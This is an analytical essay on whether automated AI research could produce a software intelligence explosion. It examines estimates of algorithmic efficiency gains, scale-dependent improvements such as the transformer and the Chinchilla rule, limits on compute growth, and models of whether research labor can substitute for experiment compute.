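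That exceeds Byrnes's estimate, but some of the tricks probably work only for a model of that size. The speedrun also shows that the yearly rate of improvement depends on effort as well as on how hard the ideas are to find, because the volunteers took about two years to make gains that the calculation spreads over seven.

Systems work, which makes better use of the same chips, is worth a lot of money but can't keep multiplying efficiency. A training run can't use more than 100 percent of a chip's capacity, and published runs from 2019 to 2024 already used between 30 and 55 percent. Much of the work only prevents losses as clusters grow. Suppose a company buys more chips, communication delays cut the share of capacity it uses from 60 to 40 percent, and its engineers bring it back to 60. They might count this as a 1.5-fold software gain, but compared with the previous year, the company just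 has more chips. Multiplying that gain by the growth in chips counts part of the progress twice. Byrnes suspects that such double counting explains part of the 4-fold yearly gain that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed comes from better methods.

As a check on his breakdown, Byrnes used nanochat, a small model by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. It cost $73 to train, while GPT-2 had cost about $43,000 seven years earlier. Byrnes splits the 600-fold saving into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from systems work and 8 from data. He chose these numbers to fit the total, so they show only that his account is possible. Excluding cheaper hardware, the saving is 100-fold, or about 1.9-fold a year.

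Byrnes argues that slow progress in algorithms makes a sudden jump more likely. If researchers got close to the best possible version of the Transformer soon after inventing it, they might do the same with a more brain-like method, leaving little time between its discovery and superintelligence. The speedrun is some evidence against this, because volunteers were still finding large savings in a very well-studied model many years later.

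Estimates from the speedrun, nanochat and the data experiment are all below 2-fold a year, while those from studies of released models are 3-fold or more. Part of the gap is probably due to what the small projects leave out, including reinforcement learning, expert-written data and most distillation. Model size may also contribute, since all three used models about the size of GPT-2 or smaller, and some improvements may save much more compute in larger training runs.

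## Whether efficiency gains need larger training runs

An improvement is scale-dependent if its compute efficiency gain grows with the size of the training run. If most past gains came from such improvements, developers got them by combining a few good ideas with ever more chips, and AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips could not repeat those gains in the same way.

### Two lines with different slopes

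On a chart with capability on the vertical axis and training compute on the horizontal axis, marked in factors of ten, models trained with the same method at different sizes fall roughly on a rising line. A scale-independent improvement shifts the whole line to the left. If it cuts the compute needed to a third, it does so for small and large models alike. A scale-dependent improvement makes the line steeper, so the old and new lines may nearly touch where training runs are small and be far apart where they are large.

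When an idea makes the line steeper, developers can gain more from it each year just by training larger models. Byrnes gives an example in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Suppose developers switch from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then change only the size of their training runs until 2025. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows tenfold in that time, the usual methods of measuring software progress will show an extra tenfold gain, although nobody has improved the software since 2018.

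### Removing improvements one at a time

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to account for Epoch AI's estimate that algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, removed its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss.

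No single improvement made a large difference. The biggest gain, 1.87-fold, came from changing where the network applies normalization, a step that keeps its internal numbers in a stable range. A modern optimizer, the rule for adjusting the parameters during training, gave a 1.67-fold gain, and a newer way of representing word order gave a 1.44-fold gain.

Even these figures are probably too high, because the gains don't multiply. Gundlach and colleagues undid four improvements at once to approximate the original 2017 transformer. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run far worse than it did in the Model T because the parts around it don't fit.

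All the changes they tested, including the switch from LSTMs to transformers, together gave a 7.9-fold gain at about 10¹⁵ FLOP. They multiplied this by estimates from other studies of 2-fold for mixture-of-experts designs, 3-fold for better datasets and 1.6-fold for better ways of dividing text into tokens. The total was only 76-fold, about 1/290 of Epoch AI's estimate.

### LSTMs against transformers

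Next, they trained both kinds of network at many sizes, from 1.6 million parameters up to about 20 million for the LSTMs and 29 million for the transformers. For each kind, the loss followed the formula

loss = 1.9 + A × compute^(−α)

where 1.9 is the error that remains however good the model is, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The slope α was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for transformers. Ten times as much compute therefore removed 14 percent of an LSTM's avoidable error but 19 percent of a transformer's. For an LSTM to keep up, its compute has to grow as the transformer's compute to the power 0.093 ÷ 0.067, or 1.39. The transformer's efficiency gain over the LSTM then grows as compute to the power 0.39.

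Anson Ho of Epoch AI quotes two gains from an earlier version of the paper, 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. They imply a similar exponent:

ln(26 ÷ 6.3) ÷ ln(30) ≈ 0.42

Extending that trend gives very large gains:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Transformer's gain over the LSTM | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 6.3 | within the tested range |
| 3 × 10¹⁶ | 26 | within the tested range |
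| 10¹⁸ | about 110 | extrapolation |
| 10²⁰ | about 760 | extrapolation |
| 10²³ | about 14,000 | extrapolation |

A small change in the exponent has a large effect on the gain over such a wide range. Lowering the exponent from 0.42 to 0.39 reduces the gain at 10²³ from 14,000-fold to about 9,000-fold.

### The two changes behind most of the gain

The second scale-dependent change was a correction to how developers divide compute between model size and data. Under the Kaplan rule of 2020, a developer with ten times as much compute would make the model 5.4 times as large and train it on 1.9 times as much text. Under the Chinchilla rule of 2022, the developer would make the model 2.8 times as large and use 3.5 times as much text. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the benefit from the published Chinchilla formula instead of training models to measure it. The two rules perform about equally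 well at 10²⁰ FLOP. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the Chinchilla rule is 3.7 times as efficient, and in much larger runs its advantage grows roughly as the square root of compute.

This gain differs in kind from the transformer's because it comes from correcting a mistake that wastes more compute as runs grow. Byrnes suggests that nobody corrected it earlier because it wasted little until training runs were huge, and because finding it took many expensive runs. A laboratory that kept using the old rule would presumably have noticed the problem before the waste reached a factor of 50 or 100.

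Different versions of the paper give different totals. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, MIT FutureTech's own summary of the earlier version, attributes 91 percent of the gain to the two changes. It extrapolates a total gain of over 20,000-fold at 2 × 10²³ FLOP, which it treats as the frontier in 2025. The abstract that Gundlach and colleagues presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026 gives 6,930-fold for 2023, when training runs were about 15 times smaller. An exponent of 0.42 would account for the whole difference between these two totals. The latest revision lowers the 2023 total to 3,360-fold, which is the best figure to use for the period up to 2023.

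In the latest revision, the two changes together give a 1,309-fold gain, out of a total of 3,360-fold. Because gains multiply, their shares are measured in orders of magnitude. The two changes account for 3.1 of the 3.5 orders of magnitude, or 88 percent, and the transformer alone accounts for 72 percent.

The revised total is equivalent to efficiency improving 2.1-fold a year, compared with nearly 3-fold in Epoch AI's original estimate. But even this rate depends on the baseline architecture. Gundlach and colleagues compared a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers with LSTMs and found an efficiency gain that grew by 63 percent a year. When they compared the same models with ordinary transformers, the gain stayed at 2-fold.

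### What a fixed stock of chips would prevent

In Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, James Tillman uses the earlier version's figures to work out what this means for fixed compute. With training runs growing as they did, algorithms became 21,400 times as efficient between 2017 and 2025. If runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain would have been 155-fold. Software efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7, and nearly all of the gain would have come from the switch to transformers.

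A laboratory that automated its research but had a fixed stock of chips would be in a similar position. It could give its main training run a larger share of those chips, but only once or twice before it had none left for anything else. After that, its existing methods would stop yielding bigger gains each year, and it would need new ones.

However, 10¹⁸ FLOP is a tiny training run. If the limit had been 10²³, the first laboratory to switch from LSTMs to transformers would have immediately become about 14,000 times as efficient. Today's largest runs are thousands of times bigger than that. So a fixed stock of chips rules out the steady gains that came from growing training runs, but AI researchers could still make a huge jump if they found another method with a steeper slope. The jump would be larger if they started with more chips.

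This is why readers of *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* drew opposite conclusions from it. One thought a software-only explosion now looked unlikely, or at least slow. Another replied that if two changes had caused 91 percent of progress, nobody could know what a third would do. Tillman thinks the finding can support either side. It lowers the estimate of past progress at fixed compute, but it makes the past a worse guide to future progress, because very large runs may make it possible to test methods that nobody could have tested before.

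Tillman also argues that larger runs make good methods easier to recognize. If nobody had invented the transformer until 2026, even a badly built one might now be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, and researchers could hardly miss it. But human researchers have had access to very large runs for several years, and no third change of that size is publicly known. Ho similarly asks why nobody has already found innovations that would give large gains without more training compute, if they are easy to find.

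Mixture-of-experts designs may be a partial exception. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a 2-fold gain at every scale, but Tillman cites one study that estimates a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and another that estimates 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP. In both, the gain was still rising with scale. The two estimates disagree badly, but if either is roughly right, scale-dependent changes account for even more of past progress than Gundlach and colleagues found, and developers have discovered at least one such change since the transformer.

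After looking into this evidence, Ho came to think a software intelligence explosion was less likely, because most models of such an explosion ignore the growth of training runs as a source of software progress. He still sees about a 15 percent chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year once AI has automated AI research.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

The LSTMs in these experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP and the transformers less than 10¹⁸, so a claim about 10²³ FLOP extrapolates by at least five orders of magnitude. The final experiments took three days on eight V100s, a chip from 2017. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the slopes 25 percent larger or smaller, holding the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain in 2023 ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two changes still caused most of the measured gain in every case, so the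 paper supports their importance much better than it supports any particular total.

The LSTM's slope is the less reliable of the two measurements. Other researchers have found similar slopes for transformers, but there is little research on how to train LSTMs well at larger sizes. Better settings might narrow the gap, as they did for SGD, an older optimizer that researchers had long considered far worse for transformers. The experiments could also understate the gap, because they used passages of only 128 tokens and one of the transformer's main strengths is connecting words that are far apart.

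A second reply is that Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data or the later stages of training. This is a large omission if better data caused most of the progress. But gains from data may depend on scale too. Tillman cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which found that removing poor text helps small models but helps less as compute grows, until not filtering works best. If that holds generally, the 12-fold gain from newer datasets in the small-model experiment on Patel's site would be smaller in a large model.

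Reinforcement learning may help larger models more. A model can learn from its correct answers only if it sometimes produces them, so reinforcement learning does little for very small models. Ho thinks it would probably have been a waste of time with GPT-2. Tillman expects its gains to rise with scale but says nobody has measured this properly, partly because reinforcement learning follows several other stages of training that also affect the result.

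Ho's strongest counterexample is that models became much more capable in 2025 without much growth in training compute. Ho thinks better data explains this more easily than larger training runs do. The 2025 gains are good evidence that a laboratory can make large improvements for a while at a constant scale. But developers made those gains on models that were already large, and may have been using up opportunities that earlier scaling had created.

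Scale dependence also doesn't explain all of the measured progress. Ho's best guess is that software becomes 10 times as efficient each year, but the earlier version of the paper accounts for only a 2.23-fold gain a year at 10²³ FLOP. If Ho is right, most of the recent improvement came from something the experiments didn't cover.

### The nanoGPT study

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea on nanoGPT, a simple copy of GPT-2's design. They divided improvements into compute-independent ones, which should help at any size, and compute-dependent ones, which should help mainly in large runs. They trained models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps each, and compared how many steps each version needed to reach the same loss. A gain below 1 means the change made training less efficient.

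| Change | Expected type | Gain, smaller model | Gain, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary encoding of word order | independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalization | independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| FlashAttention | independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

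FlashAttention arranges calculations to suit a chip's memory, so it saves time without reducing the number of steps. It cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320. Multi-query attention reduces the memory a trained model needs to run, and sparse attention compares each word with only some of the earlier words.

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that compute-independent methods could keep improving models even if nobody could get more chips. Their results make this less certain. The combined gain from the three compute-independent methods fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. If it kept falling, little would be left in a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but in this experiment the gain seemed to depend on scale.

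The two compute-dependent methods did better in the larger model, as predicted, but their exact gains are doubtful. Both methods ended with a lower loss than the unmodified larger model, which should have given a gain above 1 under the study's definition. Correcting the gains would strengthen the case that the methods improve with scale, though neither comes close to the 20-fold to 50-fold gain that Sanderson and colleagues estimate for the transformer from published results.

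### Josephson's argument

Henry Josephson, who worked on the nanoGPT study, estimates in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) that compute-dependent methods account for perhaps 99 percent of the total efficiency gain so far. These methods can look useless or harmful in small models, so researchers need a lot of compute to develop them and confirm that they work. Josephson concludes from the study that a software intelligence explosion would depend on how easily AI could find such methods.

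Tom Davidson objected that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that software progress hasn't slowed even though few laboratories can afford frontier-scale runs. Josephson replied that leading laboratories now use dozens or hundreds of H100s for experiments they consider small, and that these are large enough to reveal many scale-dependent effects. At the speed Grok 4's chips achieved, 100 H100s would perform about 3 × 10²² FLOP in a week, more than Gundlach and colleagues' figure for a frontier training run in 2023.

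Josephson's reply explains why progress has continued, but it weakens the argument for a bottleneck. If a scale-dependent gain can be found by running 100 chips for a week, a laboratory with hundreds of thousands of chips can look for many such gains without buying more chips.

The transformer, the most important scale-dependent improvement so far, showed its advantage in a training run that is trivial by today's standards. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced it, estimated that the basic version took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to train and that the best earlier English-to-German translation system had needed about 23 times as much. One H100 could now repeat the transformer's run in under two hours. Some methods' advantages may be much harder to spot at small scale, and research on speech found that LSTMs did better than transformers in small models.

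The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek trained its V3 model with limited access to chips. The final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on more powerful chips and performed about as well or worse. Josephson notes that the methods that helped DeepSeek most were compute-dependent. So DeepSeek saved a lot of compute without a larger run than Meta's, but its run was already large enough for those methods to work. Differences in data and engineering quality may also explain part of the saving.

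### How fast training runs can grow

If the largest gains need bigger runs, takeoff can go only as fast as companies can add compute. According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020. At that rate it grows only 1.7-fold in four months, so a takeoff lasting months would have to rely mostly on the chips that existed at the start. In a takeoff lasting several years, growth in compute could matter a great deal.

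The 5-fold rate will be hard to keep up. The cost of a frontier run has been growing 3.5-fold a year. If Grok 4 cost $490 million in 2025, a frontier run in 2030 would cost around $260 billion at that rate. Growth may already have slowed, since Epoch AI knows of no larger run since Grok 4, though companies may be keeping their largest runs secret.

Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer training runs. It estimates that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense, and that frontier models will reach this limit around 2027. If a third of the growth in orders of magnitude disappeared, compute would grow about 2.9-fold a year instead of 5-fold, unless companies added chips faster.

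Electricity is another constraint. The largest AI data centers now use nearly a gigawatt, enough for about a million American homes. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity in 2025 and expects a "low double-digit" number in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, its capacity will grow 2.5-fold a year, compared with 3-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. Newer chips do more calculations with the same power, so compute will grow somewhat faster than power capacity. According to 蕃新聞's *超大規模雲端商拚AI基建 2026年資本支出估破6000億美元* (2026), a news report from Taiwan, power supply has replaced physical space as the main bottleneck for new data centers.

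Companies are still increasing their spending quickly. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports a TrendForce forecast that nine large cloud companies will spend $957 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, 106 percent more than in 2025, and over $1.5 trillion in 2027, a further 60 percent increase. If the cost of a given amount of computing falls by 30 percent a year, as *The Price of Progress* assumed, the 2027 budget will buy about 2.3 times as much compute as the 2026 one. The true figure is probably lower, because EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) attributes part of the increase to more expensive components. Memory and packaging already limited the supply of AI chips in 2025.

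The supply of computing power can also rise suddenly. Epoch AI found that the computing power Broadcom shipped in TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. Thoelcke (2026) reports in *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* that companies that rent out chips have customers lined up for years to come, even though analysts have begun to trim their forecasts for the AI buildout.

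Financing may become the tighter limit. Investors now demand noticeably higher returns for the risk of lending to companies and are becoming less willing to fund AI projects, according to research by the investment bank Jefferies reported in 金融界's *杰富瑞：四大科技巨头2027年资本开支一致预期达1.04万亿美元* (2026). Jefferies columnist Christopher Wood thinks the spending race may peak in 2026, or at least pause. Analysts nevertheless expect, on average, that the four biggest American spenders will have combined capital spending of $1.04 trillion in 2027.

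If software gains still depend on scale as they did in the move from LSTMs to transformers, slower growth in compute would slow progress both directly and by reducing those gains. With an exponent of 0.42, a 5-fold annual increase in training compute also makes the software about twice as efficient relative to the old method, so effective compute grows almost 10-fold. With a 2.5-fold annual increase, effective compute grows less than 4-fold. To make up the difference, AI researchers would have to find new methods that make training about 2.7 times as efficient every year.

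## Whether research labor can replace experiment compute

AI researchers would have to run experiments to keep finding new methods. If a million of them shared the same chips, most might spend their time waiting. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), five researchers at leading AI companies considered what would happen if research labor grew 900-fold. Their answers suggested that experiment compute would probably be a bottleneck.

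Choosing experiments more carefully would help, but skeptics argue that the benefit is limited because each new idea takes more experiments to find than the last.

### A formula with a ceiling

Economists often describe how two inputs combine with this formula:

Y = (aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is experiment compute and L is research labor. All three equal 1 today, so a Y of 5 means progress five times as fast as now. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters today. If a is 0.4, for example, 1 percent more compute makes progress 0.4 percent faster. The parameter ρ sets how easily compute and labor can replace each other, and it determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

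Suppose K stays at 1 and L grows without limit. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks toward zero, and the formula reduces to

maximum Y = a^(1/ρ)

With a = 0.5 and ρ = −0.2, an unlimited number of researchers could speed up progress by a factor of at most 0.5^(−5), or 32. With ρ = −0.5, the maximum is 0.5^(−2), or 4.

| ρ | σ | Pace with 10 times the labor | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Unlimited labor |
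|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | no ceiling |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |

Erdil and Barnett used a figure from manufacturing, σ = 0.7, which caps the speedup in progress at about fivefold. This doesn't limit the total amount of progress, so it doesn't by itself explain why they expect an explosion to end after less than a tenfold improvement.

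The ceiling also depends heavily on a. If ρ is −0.2, the ceiling is about 400 when a is 0.3, 32 when a is 0.5, and about 8 when a is two-thirds.

### Evidence from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate of σ for AI research. They assumed that companies choose the cheapest mix of staff and compute that gets the research done. In that case,

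ln(compute ÷ staff) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + a constant

When compute becomes half as expensive relative to staff, a company that keeps the same compute per employee has an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0, and one that doubles its compute per employee has a σ of 1. Compute and staff are good substitutes when σ is above 1.

Whitfill and Wu collected data on DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, in each case up to 2024. They took headcounts from PitchBook, a business database that doesn't separate researchers from other staff. For wages, they used DeepMind's accounts and OpenAI's filings from its early years as a nonprofit, and filled the gaps with job postings, salary websites and news reports. They based the price of compute on rental rates for the chips each company was probably using.

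They had no direct figures for research compute, so they based theirs on Epoch AI's estimates of the compute used to train each company's models. They assumed that every company, in every year, used a third as much compute for research as for training, because a news report had given that ratio for OpenAI's spending in 2024.

They estimated σ in two ways, measuring research compute first as an amount of calculation and then as the number of experiments near the size of a frontier training run that the company could run.

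| Data used | σ, counting total compute | σ, counting frontier-scale experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onward | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

A σ of 2.58 means that labor can readily replace compute, so a shortage of chips need not stop an explosion. A negative σ is impossible in this model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

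The answers differ because compute got cheaper while frontier-scale experiments got more expensive. Suppose the price of a calculation falls tenfold while the largest training runs grow a hundredfold. An experiment using 1 percent as much compute as the largest run now costs ten times as much as before. Companies have also spent a growing share of their research money on compute. If the relevant input is calculations, companies bought so many more as the price fell that their total spending rose, as we would expect if compute easily replaces labor. If the relevant input is frontier-scale experiments, companies spent more on them even as they got more expensive, which suggests they had no substitute.

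Whitfill and Wu don't settle which version is right. The first has better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't change the estimate, and doing so changes it completely. The first version is also less stable than their summary suggests. They describe the results as similar in every check, but the estimate in the last row is 0.89, and a value below 1 means that compute imposes a ceiling. With a = 0.5, that ceiling would be a little over 300, too high to matter much early on.

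The second version depends heavily on the guess that research always uses a third as much compute as training. Under that assumption, the number of frontier-scale experiments a company can run never changes. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be "badly wrong" if the true ratio has shifted. The one-third ratio is also doubtful, since Epoch AI estimated that final training runs took only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't affect σ if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

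The data also cover only human researchers and treat them as interchangeable. At best, the data show what happens when a company hires more people, but AI researchers might also think faster or have better ideas than the existing staff.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls the findings inconclusive. Without a reliable value for σ, people modeling AI progress have made opposite simplifications. Whitfill and colleagues treated experiment compute as the only input that matters for software progress, partly to make their calculation easier. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves out the experiment bottleneck.

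### Davidson's replies

Tom Davidson responded to the compute objection a few months before Whitfill and Wu's paper, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which Forethought published as a rough research note. Davidson thinks ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0, which would mean that compute holds back an explosion only in its later stages.

Part of the case that research labor can replace compute is that factories are a poor guide to AI research. Estimates of ρ often come from places where the ratio of labor to equipment varied by only about a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion would multiply research labor by thousands or more. Estimates over longer periods also tend to show weaker bottlenecks, perhaps because companies eventually reorganize to use extra workers. AI researchers that think quickly might reorganize a laboratory in days. This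 is a good reason to distrust the manufacturing figure, but it gives little support to any other value. Reorganizing would help only if research can be done with far fewer chips.

Factory studies also don't measure the effect of smarter workers. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be 6 times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. If that is right, the ceiling on the speedup can't be as low as 4 or 5 times. But the survey was small, and the respondents were guessing about a hypothetical company.

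Davidson's most practical suggestion is to run smaller, better-chosen experiments. AI researchers could design each one more carefully, stop it as soon as the result was clear, and use a series of small tests to predict how a method would perform at full size. The transformer showed its advantage in a tiny training run, though Josephson argues that the methods that help most at large scale take the most compute to find. If a laboratory can learn as much from experiments a tenth of the size, it can run ten times as many, but nobody knows how small experiments can get before their results become misleading.

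More efficient software would also let a laboratory run more experiments on the same chips, at least on models of a fixed ability. *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* makes the related criticism that the ceiling formula describes a single moment and leaves out how discoveries make the same chips more productive later. In the formula, doubling K doubles the ceiling, so a laboratory whose software kept improving might never reach a fixed limit.

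Whether research labor can replace experiment compute depends on how large an experiment must be to be useful. Imagine a laboratory that can run 100 experiments, each using 1 percent of the compute of its largest training run. If its software becomes ten times as efficient, it can run 1,000 experiments on models as capable as the old test models. But its next full-sized model will also benefit from the improvement, and if useful tests must still use 1 percent as much compute as that model, the laboratory can run only 100 of them. Whitfill and Wu point out that the efficiency gain then cancels out. The laboratory could delay training bigger models and keep testing at the old level, but only while it kept finding improvements there.

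Davidson replies that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments has fallen over the past decade. Because software progress didn't slow down, he argues, those experiments can't have been the bottleneck. In the forum discussion of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a reader questioned whether the number had fallen for individual companies. A company that raises its spending per model from $1 million to $100 million can also raise its experiment budget a hundredfold, and still afford 500 experiments at a thousandth of full size. Davidson still thought that training runs had grown faster than companies' compute, but wasn't confident. If companies kept spending more on experiments, steady software progress is weak evidence against a bottleneck.

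Davidson also argues that some improvements don't need large experiments. AI researchers could write better scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and manage long tasks, or have models generate better training data. If any one of these methods produced large enough gains, shortages elsewhere wouldn't matter.

But one route may not be able to replace another. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers a model that relies on two processes, only one of which AI can improve. Amdahl's law applies here too, so progress speeds up briefly and then stalls until AI can improve the other process. The areas where ideas take the least compute to test, such as code speed, may also have the least room for improvement.

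Davidson's range for ρ is based mainly on a judgment about the maximum speed-up. Davidson finds a maximum below 10 implausible, and one below 30 somewhat implausible, because there are so many ways to use abundant labor. This is informed guesswork, based partly on conversations with AI researchers. The range also depends on setting a at 0.5. If a is two-thirds, a ρ of −0.2 gives a maximum speed-up of about 8, which Davidson would reject.

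The difference between −0.2 and 0 also matters in the early stages, although Davidson suggests it is negligible. With 1,000 times the labor, progress would be 10 times as fast at −0.2 and 32 times as fast at 0. Both are very fast, but the slower rate would leave considerably more time to prepare.

### Compute per researcher since 2012

In the same discussion, Ryan Greenblatt made a stronger historical argument against a low ceiling. In the 13 years after AlexNet, compute for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude, while labor on frontier AI grew by only three or four. If neither input could replace the other, such uneven growth should have made extra researchers nearly worthless in 2012 or extra chips nearly worthless now, but companies pay a great deal for both.

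Another reader objected that prices had changed enormously too. As chips get cheaper, companies will use more compute per researcher even if compute and labor are fairly poor substitutes. That is correct, but if they are poor substitutes, companies should also spend a shrinking share of their money on compute as it gets cheaper. Greenblatt notes that AI companies' share of spending on compute has not shrunk.

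Davidson found the argument compelling against the simple formula, and became more confident that ρ is above −0.2. The argument is much weaker if the scarce input is frontier-scale experiments, because their number hasn't grown by many orders of magnitude. Davidson guessed that useful research labor, after allowing for people getting in each other's way, had grown about tenfold in a decade. If labor has grown tenfold relative to experiments and ρ is −0.4, 1 percent more labor still speeds up progress by about 0.28 percent, down from 0.5 percent before that growth. That is consistent with what companies do now, and also with a ceiling on progress not far above the present pace.

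Greenblatt also imagined a company with OpenAI's chips whose researchers think ten times more slowly than OpenAI's and are no better than OpenAI's median employee. Progress there might be ten times slower. In that case, it would be a strange coincidence if researchers who think ten times faster than OpenAI's, and are all as good as its best, made little difference.

Davidson replied that the slow company would have idle chips, while real researchers constantly ask for more compute. Real companies may therefore be near the point where more labor stops helping, even though the slow company is not. Still, Davidson considered the slow-company argument the best one against the version based on frontier-scale experiments, because even slow researchers could use spare chips to automatically search many designs.

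### Greenblatt's equation

Greenblatt prefers a formula without a ceiling. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, which he wrote in April 2026 to assess a reported speed-up at Anthropic, uses

pace of software progress = labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

The earlier formula takes this form when ρ is 0. Labor here means labor uplift, which is how many times faster human researchers would have to work without AI to match what they achieve with it. Each doubling of labor alone makes progress 1.46 times as fast, while doubling both inputs makes it twice as fast.

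The exponents are guesses. Greenblatt earlier estimated that researchers with a tenth of the compute would work about 2.5 times more slowly, which implies a compute exponent of 0.4. He also considers labor exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, and he trusts the equation only for changes of less than about 30-fold.

| Formula | 4 times the labor | 10 times | 30 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| labor^0.7 × compute^0.3 | 2.6 | 5.0 | 10.8 |
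| labor^0.55 × compute^0.45 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Same weights, but with ρ = −0.2 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| labor^0.3 × compute^0.7 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.8 |

Within this range, the exponents matter more than whether there is a ceiling. The formula in the third row can never exceed 54, but at 30 times the labor its result is closer to Greenblatt's main estimate than the result of either alternative without a ceiling. Predictions about the first months of automated research therefore depend most on how much compute matters now. The value of ρ becomes decisive once labor has grown a thousandfold or more.

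Even without a ceiling, an explosion isn't guaranteed. Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) estimates the compute exponent from company spending. If companies spend sensibly in a competitive market, an input's exponent should equal its share of research costs. Ho and Whitfill put compute's share at about two-thirds, leaving one-third for labor. With compute fixed, software improvements then help only through labor, which cuts the effective returns to research to a third. For progress to accelerate, an estimate of r based on growth in both inputs would have to exceed 3 instead of 1, or about 1.8 with Greenblatt's exponents.

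Greenblatt has put the chance that a software-only explosion is feasible at roughly 50 percent, counting any explosion that brings effective compute to more than 500 times what existing trends would give. Davidson's estimate is 10 to 40 percent, but for a gain of at least five orders of magnitude in less than a year. That test is much more demanding, so the two may disagree less than they appear to.

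Greenblatt is also open to the possibility that more compute always helps, but extra labor can multiply the pace of progress only up to some limit. This could happen if researchers eventually reach the best possible experimental design and can learn nothing more from small experiments. The spending data can't rule out such a limit.

### Varying researchers' compute budgets

Ho and Whitfill propose randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and measuring how much each group improves the software. Because the budgets are random, a difference between the groups can't be the result of the best researchers already having the biggest budgets. Whitfill and Wu also plan randomized trials.

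*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests an experiment that varies both research labor and compute. This would be expensive, and the paper offers two cheaper options. A company could use AI researchers instead of people in the experiment, or it could ask its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

The survey could help to estimate a, but it would reveal almost nothing about ρ. With a = 0.5, the ceiling formula gives these results:

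| ρ | Pace with twice the labor | 1,000 times the labor | One-hundredth of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 32 | 0.10 |
| −0.2 | 1.40 | 10 | 0.06 |
| −0.5 | 1.37 | 3.8 | 0.03 |

An experiment to measure ρ has to change the ratio of labor to compute drastically, because no manager can tell a 41 percent speed-up from a 37 percent one. AI systems that do research make such a change possible, since a company can run a thousand copies much more easily than it can hire a thousand people. Cutting some teams' compute to a hundredth of its usual level would cost even less, and would show whether they made a tenth of their usual progress or much less.

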